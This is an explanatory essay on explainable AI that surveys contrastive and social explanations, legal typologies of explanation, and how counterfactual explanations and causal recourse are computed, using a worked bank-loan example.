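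A foil is another outcome, such as approval, whereas a counterfactual, as philosophers use the term when discussing causes, is a situation in which the supposed cause is absent, such as having no debt. Miller cites an eye-tracking experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues in which people watched two balls collide. When judging whether the collision had caused the outcome, the participants looked along the path that one ball would have taken without it.

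Some evidence that explanations are contrastive comes from a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, who asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a particular category. Those describing the robots mentioned more features overall, while those explaining concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories. Lim and Dey also found in user studies that "Why not...?" was a common question. Van Bouwel and Weber argue that not all explanations are contrastive, because people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind. But contrastive questions are typical when something unexpected happens, and applicants usually don't expect a refusal.

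A contrastive explanation takes more than separate answers to "Why P?" and "Why not Q?" Rathi's program answers "Why P and not Q?" by listing the features that favour P and then those that count against Q. For one flower, it gave petal width as the reason for the predicted species and petal length as the reason for rejecting the alternative. Miller criticises this general approach because two separate explanations do not tell the person which difference between the cases mattered.

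Everyday explanations are also *selective*, because people don't want to hear every cause of an event. Hilton diagrammed the causes of a car crash in a story only a few paragraphs long, and the diagram contained more than 20 events and 30 causes. The story came from Kahneman and Tversky, who asked people to imagine being a relative of the victim, Mr Jones, and to complete a sentence beginning "if only". When Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, people tended to undo the choice of route in their answers. When he had taken his normal route but left early, they more often undid the early departure. People who took the side of the other driver's family more often undid what that driver had done, so the causes people select also depend on whose point of view they take.

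People also prefer causes that somebody could have controlled. In a study by Girotto and colleagues, a Mr Bianchi came home too late to save his wife. Three of his delays were outside his control, such as heavy traffic, and one was his decision to stop at a bar. When imagining a different outcome, people overwhelmingly undid the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. McCloy and Byrne found a similar preference for causes that people consider inappropriate, such as stopping for a burger.

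These studies are good evidence of how people imagine things going differently, but weaker evidence of what people want from a bank's computer, because they use stories about human accidents. Miller connects the two by arguing that people give human-like traits to machines and so expect the same kinds of explanation from them. This is plausible but needs testing on actual AI decisions. The preferences are also biases. An applicant may focus on a recent debt because it is unusual and controllable, even if a fall in income hurt the application more. An explanation designed to suit that habit would be easy to accept but could mislead.

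Miller adds that explanations citing probabilities are usually less effective than those citing causes. "Most applicants like you fail to repay" will not satisfy many people unless the bank also explains why they don't repay.

Finally, explanations are *social*. They are part of an interaction in which the person explaining chooses what to include based on what the other person seems to believe. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies insects and spiders in photographs. A user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle, and it replies that the animal has eight legs. The user then asks how it knows that there are eight, how it knows that spiders have eight, and why it didn't consider an octopus. The answers come from the image, the training data and the purpose of the program, so no fixed explanation would contain the right amount of detail for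 every user.

Miller notes that the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it may have different goals. He suggests that a convincing explanation may sometimes be better than a more likely one if the aim is to win someone's trust. This is hard to reconcile with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

Miller matches questions to Pearl's three levels: "what" questions need association, "how" and "what if" questions need intervention, and "why" questions need counterfactual reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett splits "why" into "how come?", which is about cause, and "what for?", which is about purpose. Planets are round because of a physical process that has no purpose, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to be. MYCIN's tetracycline rule answered "how come?" but not "what for?". Similarly, the bank's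 formula shows that debt counts double, but not why the bank chose that weight.

### Before and after the decision

Lawyers often sort explanations by timing and scope. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) separates explanations of *system functionality* (how a system works in general) from explanations of a *specific decision*. It also separates explanations given before a decision (*ex ante*) from those given afterwards (*ex post*). Before a decision, a bank can explain only how its system works, because there is no particular refusal to explain yet. Afterwards it can explain both the system and the refusal.

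The distinction is clearest for black boxes. If the bank published its formula, anyone who knew their income and debt could work out the decision before applying, so an explanation of the system would also explain each decision. They couldn't do this from a general description of a neural network ("we consider your income, debts and payment history").

The terms are easy to confuse with similar ones from computer science. Rathi contrasts post hoc explanations with *ante hoc* ones, which are attempts to understand a model's inner workings while it is making a decision. A lawyer's ex ante explanation could be a leaflet that the bank hands out before anyone applies.

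### Audience, content and legal purpose

Holzinger and colleagues sort explanations by the relationship between the people involved. Their pathologist's list of findings was a *peer-to-peer* explanation. An *educational* explanation goes from teacher to student, and a *scientific* explanation has to meet the standards of scientific theory. One loan officer might tell another that the applicant "scored 30", which is enough between peers. A first-time borrower would need to know what the score is and why debt lowers it. A scientific explanation would need evidence about whether debt makes people miss payments, which the formula doesn't provide.

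The fullest list by content comes from the UK. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the country's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, its national institute for data science, published guidance under the title *Explaining decisions made with AI*. One of its chapters, *What goes into an explanation?*, lists six types:

- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision, in plain language.
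- **Responsibility:** who developed and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review.
- **Data:** what data the organisation used, and how.
- **Fairness:** what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- **Safety and performance:** what it did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
- **Impact:** how it considered and monitored the effects on individuals and society.

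The ICO also divides each type into *process-based* explanations, which concern how the organisation designed and ran the system, and *outcome-based* explanations, which concern one decision. Strictly speaking, responsibility explanations are entirely process-based, though the ICO still wants people to know how to ask for a review and how long it will take.

LIME, SHAP, rules and counterfactuals fall mainly under rationale, so an organisation could use every one of them and still not provide most of the explanation types on the ICO's list. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why this gap matters. Prajescu and Confalonieri report that the tax authorities' model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters. A family that received an explanation of only its own case could not have discovered that pattern, because finding it requires comparing many cases.

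The guidance has never been binding. *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes it as good practice, not a statutory code, and the ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), expects that courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases. The Information Commission is now responsible for writing it, having taken over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November its report *AdTech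 3.0* (2026) still referred to the code as future work, so for now the six types are best treated as a checklist.

Hacker and Passoth (2022), in *Varieties of AI Explanations Under the Law*, sort explanations by their legal function. Some enable people to use their rights, for example to contest a rejected application. Others are technical, or protect people from harm. Data protection law mostly concerns the enabling kind, while contract, tort and banking law call for technical and protective ones. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, similarly conclude from European and German law that each legal field needs explanations with different properties. They find that current methods don't fully meet these needs, particularly for correctness and for estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation.

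### One refusal, explained in different ways

The table applies the main types to the refused applicant. The entries about past cases, records and monitoring are invented.

| Type | What the bank could say | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Compared with an average applicant (income 50, debt 4), your income cost you 10 points and your debt cost you 2. | A developer checking which inputs moved the score |
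| Rule | We refuse anyone who earns 40 or less and has any debt. | A loan officer answering similar enquiries |
| Surrogate | Near this case, a simple weighted sum closely matches our system. | An auditor who can run the system but cannot read it |
| Factual example | We also refused someone who earned 42 and owed 6. | An applicant who suspects unequal treatment |
| Semi-factual | We would still have refused you with an income of 45. | An applicant expecting a small pay rise |
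| Counterfactual | We would have approved the loan if your debt had been 0. | An applicant who wants to know what to change |
| Precedent | In an earlier case debt outweighed income, and your case is no stronger. | A complaints panel or a lawyer |
| System functionality | The score is income minus twice the debt, and approval needs 40. | People thinking of applying, and regulators |
| Data | We took your income from a payslip and your debt from a credit agency. | An applicant who thinks a figure is wrong |
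| Responsibility | The lending team runs the system, and a senior officer reviews appeals. | An applicant who wants a human review |
| Fairness | These are our approval rates for different groups of applicants. | A regulator looking for discrimination |
| Safety and performance | This is how often our predictions were wrong, and which version we used. | A certifier or an accident investigator |
| Impact | This is what we know about what happened to people we refused. | A regulator or the bank's own board |

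Several of these types overlap. LIME produces both an attribution and a surrogate, LORE produces both rules and counterfactuals, and Rathi uses SHAP's attributions to search for counterfactuals. The typologies are therefore more useful for asking questions about an explanation than for sorting explanations into categories.

The table also shows why nobody can say which type is best in general. In the attribution, income is the main factor in the decision, while in the counterfactual, the applicant pays off the debt. Neither is mistaken, because the attribution compares the applicant with an average person and the counterfactual identifies a change that would reverse the decision. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues for this pluralism because exposing a model's inner mechanisms, making an output understandable and forming reliable generalisations about a model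 are different aims, and people should judge each kind of explanation by different criteria.

Knowing the audience isn't enough to choose between kinds of explanation either. The same applicant might first want to know where the bank got the figure of 5, then whether it treated other people the same way, and then what would get the loan approved.

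## What is a counterfactual explanation, and how is one computed?

A counterfactual explanation names a change to a model's inputs that would have produced a different output. Suppose a bank approves a loan when the applicant's income minus twice their debt is at least 40, with all amounts in thousands. It refuses an applicant who earns 40 and owes 5, because 40 − 10 = 30. One counterfactual explanation of the refusal is "if your income had been 50, the bank would have approved the loan", because 50 − 10 = 40. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining automated decisions this way and showed how to compute the explanations for models too complex to work through by hand.

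### From possible worlds to model outputs

The idea is much older than machine learning. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* traces it to David Hume, who described a cause as something without which the effect would never have existed. It is hard to say what makes such a statement true, because it concerns something that did not happen. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed an influential answer around 1970, using *possible worlds*, which are ways that things could have been. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true on this account when, among the worlds where A happens, C happens in all those most similar to ours.

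The words "most similar" are needed because an extra condition can turn a true counterfactual into a false one. A certain match would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if they had struck it in a room without oxygen. The first statement is still true, because the most similar world in which someone strikes the match has oxygen. Likewise, the applicant would score only 30 with an income of 50 and a debt of 10, but this doesn't refute "if your income had been 50, the bank would have approved the loan", because the debt stays at 5 in the most similar case.

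How to measure closeness is less clear. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, describes the usual view that closeness depends on how different respects of similarity are weighted, and asks what the weights should be. According to Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Lewis admitted that the under-specified notion of similarity was the weak spot of his theory. A computer program needs numerical values for the weights, which philosophers can leave vague.

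Wachter and colleagues took a second idea from the theory of knowledge. In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed what philosophers now call the *sensitivity* condition. Roughly, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* puts it, a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Suppose a traveller sees a mirage, believes there is water ahead, and happens to be right. The belief is true but not sensitive, because the traveller would have held it even if there were no water. Wachter and colleagues adapted the condition by adding a second fact, q. If a person would not believe p if q were false, then q helps to explain why they believe p. Applied to a model's output instead of a person's belief, this gives a counterfactual explanation.

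Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge. The main reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, is that it would let people know that they have hands without knowing that they aren't handless victims of a deceiving demon. This doesn't damage the proposal for counterfactual explanations, which doesn't require a model's outputs to be knowledge. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief even though it has nothing to do with trustworthiness. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation shows what an output depends on, whether or not the dependence is sensible.

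Their formal definition has two parts. The first gives the score and the values of the variables that produced it. The second gives different values for some of those variables and the score the model would have returned if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, although they note that several different explanations may help a person more than just the one with the smallest change.

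### Searching for a nearby input

To find the new values, Wachter and colleagues turn the usual training procedure around. Training keeps the example inputs fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the outputs fit. Their search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input until the output is the desired one. It looks for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the original input, which for the applicant is an income of 40 and a debt of 5.
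- x′ is the altered input.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input.
- y′ is the target output, here a score of 40.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the original input and the altered one.
- λ (lambda) is the penalty weight, which sets how much a miss matters compared with distance.

Leaving the input unchanged keeps the distance at 0 but misses the target by 10 points, and moving closer to the target increases the distance. Suppose that only income can change and that each extra thousand adds 0.1 to the distance. With λ at 0.01, the minimum is at an income of 45, where the score is 35. The minimum moves to 49.5 with λ at 0.1 and to 49.95 with λ at 1. The program therefore raises λ in steps and stops when the output is close enough to the target.

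An *optimiser* repeatedly works out which small adjustments to the input would lower the total, and makes them. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, and found that the choice of optimiser hardly mattered. The search can get stuck at a *local minimum*, where every small adjustment raises the total although a better answer exists further away, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

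The method needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its input, and its user must be able to calculate those changes. The phrase "without opening the black box" in the title therefore means that the applicant doesn't have to understand the model's workings, though the bank's engineers still need access to the model. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reports that researchers commonly use evolutionary methods for models whose output doesn't change smoothly, such as groups of decision trees. These methods vary a set of candidate inputs, keep the best and repeat.

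### How the distance measure decides the advice

Income and debt vary by different amounts, so simply adding up the changes would be arbitrary. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the *median absolute deviation* (MAD) of that feature, which measures how much the feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = the sum, over all features, of |change in the feature| ÷ MAD of the feature

A feature's MAD is the median distance between each person's value and the feature's median. If five applicants earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, the median is 50, the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the MAD is 10. If the last applicant earned 700 instead, the MAD would still be 10, but the standard deviation, a more common measure of spread, would rise from about 14 to about 262. Wachter and colleagues chose the MAD partly because a few extreme values affect it so little.

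Now suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 2 for debt. The applicant can reach a score of 40 by earning 10 more, a distance of 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0, or by clearing the debt, a distance of 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. The first is the closest counterfactual, so the advice is to earn more.

Suppose instead that debts vary much more among the bank's applicants, and the MAD for debt is 10. The distance for clearing the debt is now 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5, so the advice is to pay it off. The advice has changed only because the other applicants' debts are different; the applicant and the formula are the same. Both explanations are true of the model, but which one is "closest" depends on the other applicants' data and on a choice of distance measure that the applicant never sees. The measure also fails if more than half of the applicants have no debt, because the MAD for debt is then 0 and the program would have to divide by zero.

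Minimizing this distance tends to change few features because the distance grows in proportion to each change. With the original MADs, raising the score by one point adds 0.1 to the distance through income and 0.25 through debt, however much either has already changed. Replacing any part of the rise in income with a cut in debt therefore increases the distance, so the best answer changes income alone. Squaring the changes before adding them would remove this property, because the first small change to a feature would then add almost nothing. With the same MADs, the closest counterfactual would be to earn about 8.6 more and owe about 0.7 less, which is harder to explain and probably harder to act on.

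### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues tested the method on data about US law students, partly because models trained on this data are known to be biased against Black students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from three inputs: earlier grade-point average (GPA), score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT), and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. Even a network this small is hard to describe to a layperson. They report that it has 941 weights, which fits three hidden layers of 20 neurons (the two layers they describe would give 521).

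The predicted scores are scaled so that 0 is average. For five students, the researchers asked what would have to change for the prediction to be 0. They first measured distance as the sum of squared changes, without any scaling. The search treated race as a quantity that could take any value, so it gave meaningless values for race. One white student's race became 0.3, another's −1.0, and a Black student's −0.4.

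The researchers fixed this by running the search twice for each student, once with race held at 0 and once at 1, and keeping the closer answer. But the GPAs then became absurd, because a one-point change in GPA counted the same as a one-point change on the LSAT, which has a much wider range. The second distance measure scaled the squared changes by each feature's standard deviation, and the third was the one based on the MAD. The table shows the results after the fix for race.

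| Student (predicted score) | Original data | Squared, unscaled | Squared, scaled | MAD-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.17) | GPA 3.1, LSAT 39.0, white | GPA 1.5, LSAT 38.4, white | GPA 3.0, LSAT 34.0, white | GPA 3.1, LSAT 34.0, white |
| 2 (0.54) | GPA 3.7, LSAT 48.0, white | GPA −1.6, LSAT 45.9, white | GPA 3.5, LSAT 33.1, white | GPA 3.7, LSAT 32.4, white |
| 3 (−0.77) | GPA 3.3, LSAT 28.0, Black | GPA 5.3, LSAT 28.9, white | GPA 3.4, LSAT 33.4, white | GPA 3.3, LSAT 33.5, white |
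| 4 (−0.83) | GPA 2.4, LSAT 28.5, Black | GPA 4.8, LSAT 29.4, white | GPA 2.6, LSAT 35.7, white | GPA 2.4, LSAT 35.8, white |
| 5 (−0.57) | GPA 2.7, LSAT 18.3, white | GPA 8.4, LSAT 20.6, white | GPA 2.9, LSAT 34.1, white | GPA 2.7, LSAT 34.9, white |

With the MAD, the GPA never changes, so the results are easy to put into sentences. Students 1, 2 and 5 would have an average predicted score with an LSAT of 34.0, 32.4 and 34.9 respectively. Students 3 and 4 would have one with an LSAT of 33.5 and 35.8 respectively if their race were also changed to "white". Students 1 and 2 already had above-average predictions, so their explanations describe how to get a worse one. This may help them understand the model, but it isn't useful as advice.

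The explanations for students 3 and 4 are evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. Changing race adds to the distance, so the closest counterfactual would change it only if that helped to reach the target. But an explanation that doesn't mention race does not show that the predictions are independent of it. A white student who read only their own explanation would see no mention of race, although it came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues therefore expect statistical analysis of many cases to be better than individual explanations at finding systematic bias.

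They also tried a harder problem with eight inputs, predicting diabetes risk for women of Pima heritage. They kept every value within the range of the training data and looked for changes that would give a risk score of 0.5. One woman would have had a score of 0.51 with an insulin level of 154.3. Another needed changes to both insulin and glucose.

In both experiments, the search treated the inputs as independent, so it could change one without changing the others. Wachter and colleagues defend this assumption for checking records, since a typing error in one field needn't affect another. The assumption is less justified for people who plan to act on the explanation, because changing one thing often changes others.

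### Valid, sparse, plausible and diverse

Researchers have since named several of the properties that these experiments showed to be important. One is *validity*, which means that the altered input produces the desired output. The penalty method doesn't guarantee this. In the loan example, it stopped at an income of 49.95 and a score of 39.95, which the bank would refuse. Artelt and colleagues instead make validity a strict condition and look for the smallest change that leads the model to give the desired decision. The program must then reject an income of 49.95 and accept 50.

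*Sparsity* means changing few features. The MAD-based distance encourages this, but minimising the number of changed features is more direct. For the applicant, earning 10 more and clearing the debt then tie, because each changes one feature. Counting also ignores the size of the change, so earning 1,000 more would be just as good as earning 10 more.

*Plausibility* means that the altered input could belong to a real case. A GPA of −1.6 is implausible. Artelt and colleagues describe one method that adds a second function to label each input as plausible or not. The search accepts only inputs labelled plausible, so the result depends on how well that function labels them. A crude version, used in the diabetes experiment, keeps each value within the range of the training data, but this would still allow impossible combinations of ordinary values.

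*Diversity* means offering explanations that differ from one another, so that a person who can't change one thing may be able to change another. Wachter and colleagues suggest keeping the different local minima found from random starting points. This doesn't work for the loan formula, because the total has only one minimum. With the original MADs, every search ends with "earn more", and the applicant isn't told about the debt. The bank would have to hold income at 40 and search again, as the researchers did when they held race at 0 and then at 1.

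### The same search can fool a model

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a model go wrong. Researchers have made a 3-D printed turtle that an image classifier labels as a rifle. Programs find both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations by looking for a small change to the input that alters the output. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this and describe one method of finding adversarial examples as "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and calculated limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

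Wachter and colleagues give two reasons why counterfactuals explain decisions while adversarial examples confuse people, even though the mathematics is the same. Standard adversarial methods make tiny changes to many pixels instead of larger changes to a few features. The altered images also lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they don't describe possible worlds.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that neither sparsity nor possibility distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Other researchers have made networks misclassify most of their test images by changing a single pixel in each, which is as sparse as a change can be but explains nothing. Adversarial images also still work when printed and photographed, so it is hard to call them impossible. Browne and Swift think the difference lies in what the inputs mean. A loan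 applicant understands a reference to "your income", but the redness of one pixel means nothing to someone who wants to know why a network labelled a picture as a building. They suggest computing counterfactuals from meaningful features inside the network, where researchers can find them. For example, a user might be told that the label would have been "car" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active.

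Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations in two ways. An adversarial example must be misclassified, meaning that the model's output is wrong by some independent standard, whereas a counterfactual explanation need not be. A counterfactual explanation should be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example can be further away as long as the model misclassifies it. Freiesleben imagines a loan applicant who gets approved by claiming to own two more pets than she has. The approval is a mistake because no fact about her has changed.

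Each account covers something that the other misses. Browne and Swift explain why counterfactuals work badly on raw pixels, but people can also lie about meaningful inputs such as income and debt. If the refused applicant falsely enters a debt of 0, the bank's program receives the same numbers as it would if the applicant had paid off the debt. The trick and the explanation then differ only in whether the debt figure is true, as Freiesleben's account suggests. Freiesleben's account is harder to apply when nobody can say which output is correct. A handwritten six is a six whatever the network outputs, but Browne and Swift point out that a loan decision has no such independent right answer.

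### Five types of counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations can make different kinds of claims. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) listed nine properties a method might have, such as always giving an answer, and worked out which combinations are possible. They found five types of counterfactual in two groups. A *necessary reason* is something about the case whose absence would change the decision, while a *sufficient reason* is something whose presence would change it. A *global* reason applies to everyone with the same decision, and the other types apply to one person.

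To compare them, suppose the bank recorded only incomes of 30, 40 or 50 and debts of 0 or 5. Its formula would approve three combinations: 40 with no debt, 50 with no debt, and 50 with a debt of 5. The table explains why the bank refused the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 5.

| Type | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Everyone who gets this decision has this in common | None, because the refused cases share no single income or debt |
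| Sceptical necessary | Changing this about the applicant, to any other value, changes the decision | A debt of 5 |
| Global sufficient | Nobody with these values gets this decision | An income of 40 and a debt of 0 |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, using only values that are new to the applicant | An income of 50 |
| Credulous sufficient | These new values change this applicant's decision, but others who have them may still get it | A debt of 0 |

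The last row is only "credulous", because someone with an income of 30 and no debt is still refused. Amgoud and Cooper prove that every distance-based method, including that of Wachter and colleagues, produces this weakest type. They also prove that no method can combine three properties: always giving an answer, using only new values, and guaranteeing that nobody with those values gets the original decision. Distance-based methods have the first two but not the third, so their explanations should not be treated as general rules.

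Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. They base this on general findings about human preferences rather than on a test of the five types with users. Their theory also assumes that each feature has a finite list of values. In the example, a debt of 5 is a necessary reason only because the sole alternative is 0. If the bank also recorded debts of 6, changing the debt from 5 to 6 would not reverse the refusal, so a debt of 5 would no longer be a necessary reason. Necessary reasons will therefore often not exist for amounts of money.

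### How hard is it to find the closest one?

Wachter and colleagues describe counterfactuals as simple to compute, and finding one that works is simple on their examples, but finding the closest one can be much harder. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which such an algorithm can check a proposed proof that the answer is "yes". A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If P and NP are different, as most researchers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem.

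Artelt and colleagues collected the known results on how hard it is to compute the closest counterfactual. This takes polynomial time for a single decision tree or for a weighted sum with a threshold, like the bank's formula. The problem is NP-hard for common neural networks and for combinations of several trees or several weighted sums. Requiring plausibility can make it NP-hard even for one weighted sum, if the plausibility function is a neural network.

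They also prove that accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem easy in general. For neural networks with one hidden layer, combinations of trees, and models that classify a case by its nearest neighbours, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that the sum of the penalties for missing the target and for changing the input is within a factor of 2ⁿ of the lowest possible, where n is the size of the model. The result still holds if the exponent is n² or any other polynomial in n.

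How much this matters in practice depends on the theorems' two assumptions. The first is that P and NP are different, which nobody has proved or refuted. A faster algorithm for one of the hard problems would not affect the theorems unless it ran in polynomial time. The second assumption, that all of a model's inputs are yes-or-no features, is more restrictive. Incomes, debts and exam scores aren't like that, and Artelt and colleagues say that inputs with a continuous range of values remain largely unexplored. One of the few results for such inputs concerns nearest-neighbour models. Finding the closest counterfactual is NP-hard if distance is the sum of the changes, but takes polynomial time if it is the ordinary straight-line distance. So the kind of distance that gives short explanations can also be harder to minimise.

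The theorems also describe the worst case, and counterfactuals may be easier to compute for many real models. Artelt and colleagues suggest aiming for a reasonably good counterfactual instead of the best one, and note that ordinary search methods often find useful explanations even when they stop at a local minimum.

A counterfactual can be true without being the closest one. The bank can check "with an income of 50, we would have approved the loan" by running its model once on the new numbers, however complicated the model is. But Amgoud and Cooper show that, for models with yes-or-no inputs, checking that no smaller change would have worked is about as hard as the NP-hard problems above. A bank that uses a neural network can therefore safely tell an applicant that a change would have been enough, but it usually can't promise that the change was the smallest one.

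## Do counterfactual explanations reveal causes and give workable advice?

A bank approves a loan if the applicant's income minus twice their debt, in thousands, is at least 40, so it refuses an applicant who earns 40 and owes 5. It tells them, "If your income had been 50, the bank would have approved the loan." This may be a claim about the formula, which the bank can check by redoing the sum. Or it may be a claim about what would happen in the applicant's life if they really earned more, which depends on facts that the formula doesn't contain.

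### A review of 25 algorithms

Chou, Moreira and colleagues object that most counterfactual methods have no basis in a theory of causes. For their 2021 review, *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, they searched three academic databases for work on AI, explanation, and causes or counterfactuals. They narrowed the results with a topic model, which groups papers by the words that tend to occur together, and then selected 240 papers by hand. They classified 25 algorithms that can explain any model, and only one used a formal theory of causality. That algorithm computes *recourse*, something a person can do to obtain a better decision.

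Chou and colleagues conclude that most of the algorithms they reviewed produce "spurious correlations rather than cause/effects relationships". In their abstract they write that current algorithms therefore "cannot promote causability", but later they write only that the algorithms "might not". The weaker wording is better supported, because causability concerns what a person understands, and they examined how the algorithms work without testing anyone's understanding.

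They think a system needs five things to promote causability:

- Its explanations rest on a formal theory of causality.
- Its explanations are counterfactual.
- It adapts explanations to the user, since a doctor and a member of the public want different information.
- Users can question it, for instance by asking what changes if a patient has a fever.
- It adds knowledge of the subject, so that the model's internal quantities mean something to people.

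The review reports mixed evidence about whether causal information helps. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, it improved the decisions of people with no prior knowledge of the task, but not those of people who already had relevant knowledge.

### True of the model, perhaps false of the world

Every valid counterfactual describes a causal relationship in the model, so the charge of spurious correlation is wrong as applied to the model. Two things are spuriously correlated if they occur together without either affecting the other. But when the bank changes only the income figure and runs the formula again, that change must cause any difference in the decision. In terms of Pearl's levels, this is an intervention on the model. The same holds for a neural network, provided that the bank runs the network itself and not a simpler imitation.

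The objection is much stronger when it concerns causes in the world. Carloni and colleagues warn that the term "counterfactual" has a "quite distinct" meaning in research on causality. There, changing a person's income also changes whatever the income affects, whereas a counterfactual explanation leaves every other input as it was.

Wachter and colleagues defend leaving causal models out of counterfactual explanations. To explain a diabetes prediction causally, an organisation would have to work out how age, body mass index and the number of pregnancies affect one another, then explain this to a layperson. They consider this extremely hard and possibly irrelevant, since people don't need it to check their records for mistakes. They concede that experts such as doctors may need a causal model, for example to decide which treatment would move a patient out of a risk group.

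However, Wachter and colleagues also offer counterfactuals as guidance on how to get a better decision next time, and an applicant who follows that guidance is in much the same position as the doctors.

### Working out the effects of an action

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that counterfactual explanations show people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". The paper proposes searching for the effective action that takes the least effort, instead of the successful input closest to the person's current one. This requires a *structural causal model*, a set of equations describing how each variable is produced by others.

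Suppose the refused applicant uses some of any extra income to pay off debt, so that each extra 1,000 of income removes 250 of debt. The equations, in thousands, are:

income = u₁

debt = u₂ − 0.25 × income

Here u₁ and u₂ stand for everything else that affects the applicant's income and debt, such as qualifications and past spending. Karimi and colleagues calculate the effect of an action in three steps, which they take from Pearl:

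1. **Abduction:** find the values of u₁ and u₂ that fit this applicant. An income of 40 means that u₁ = 40, and a debt of 5 means that u₂ = 5 + 0.25 × 40 = 15.
2. **Action:** replace the equation for income with the new value, 40 + r, where r is the rise. The equation for debt stays the same.
3. **Prediction:** work out everything that follows. The debt becomes 15 − 0.25 × (40 + r) = 5 − 0.25r, so the score becomes (40 + r) − 2 × (5 − 0.25r) = 30 + 1.5r.

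The score reaches 40 when r is about 6.67, so the applicant needs a rise of about 6,667. They would then earn about 46,667 and owe about 3,333. The ordinary counterfactual keeps the debt at 5,000 and so requires a rise of 10,000.

Acting on the advice can also cause other changes that cancel its benefit. Suppose a better-paid job required a car bought on credit, and each extra 1,000 of income brought 500 of new debt. If the lending rule counts debt twice, the new debt would cancel out the extra income, and no rise in income would be enough. Karimi and colleagues give the example of rice growers who follow a recommendation to plant at a higher altitude. The air there is colder, by roughly one degree for every 100 metres, so the predicted harvest may not improve.

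They prove that acting on a counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to work only if the inputs a person changes don't affect any other inputs. In the loan example, clearing the debt meets this condition. Raising income doesn't, because income affects debt, so the outcome depends on whether the extra money reduces the debt or adds to it.

A causal model also helps to separate features a person can change directly from those that change only through other features. People can't set their own credit score, for example, but it may rise when their savings do. A counterfactual search gives useless advice if it treats the score as directly adjustable, and misses a benefit of saving if it treats the score as fixed.

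Karimi and colleagues compared counterfactual and causal advice using German credit data. One 32-year-old man had requested $1,938 over 24 months, and the model classified him as risky. The counterfactual advice was to wait six years. The causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 people, the counterfactual advice required on average 39% more effort than the causal advice with one type of model and 65% more with another.

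These percentages depend on how the researchers measured effort. They divided each change by the feature's range and added up the results. The percentages also depend on the causal equations, which the researchers estimated by fitting straight lines to the data. If the equations are right, the causal method can't do worse, because it searches for the action that works with the least effort. The experiment therefore shows how much effort people might save if the equations are right, but nobody tested the equations by following the advice.

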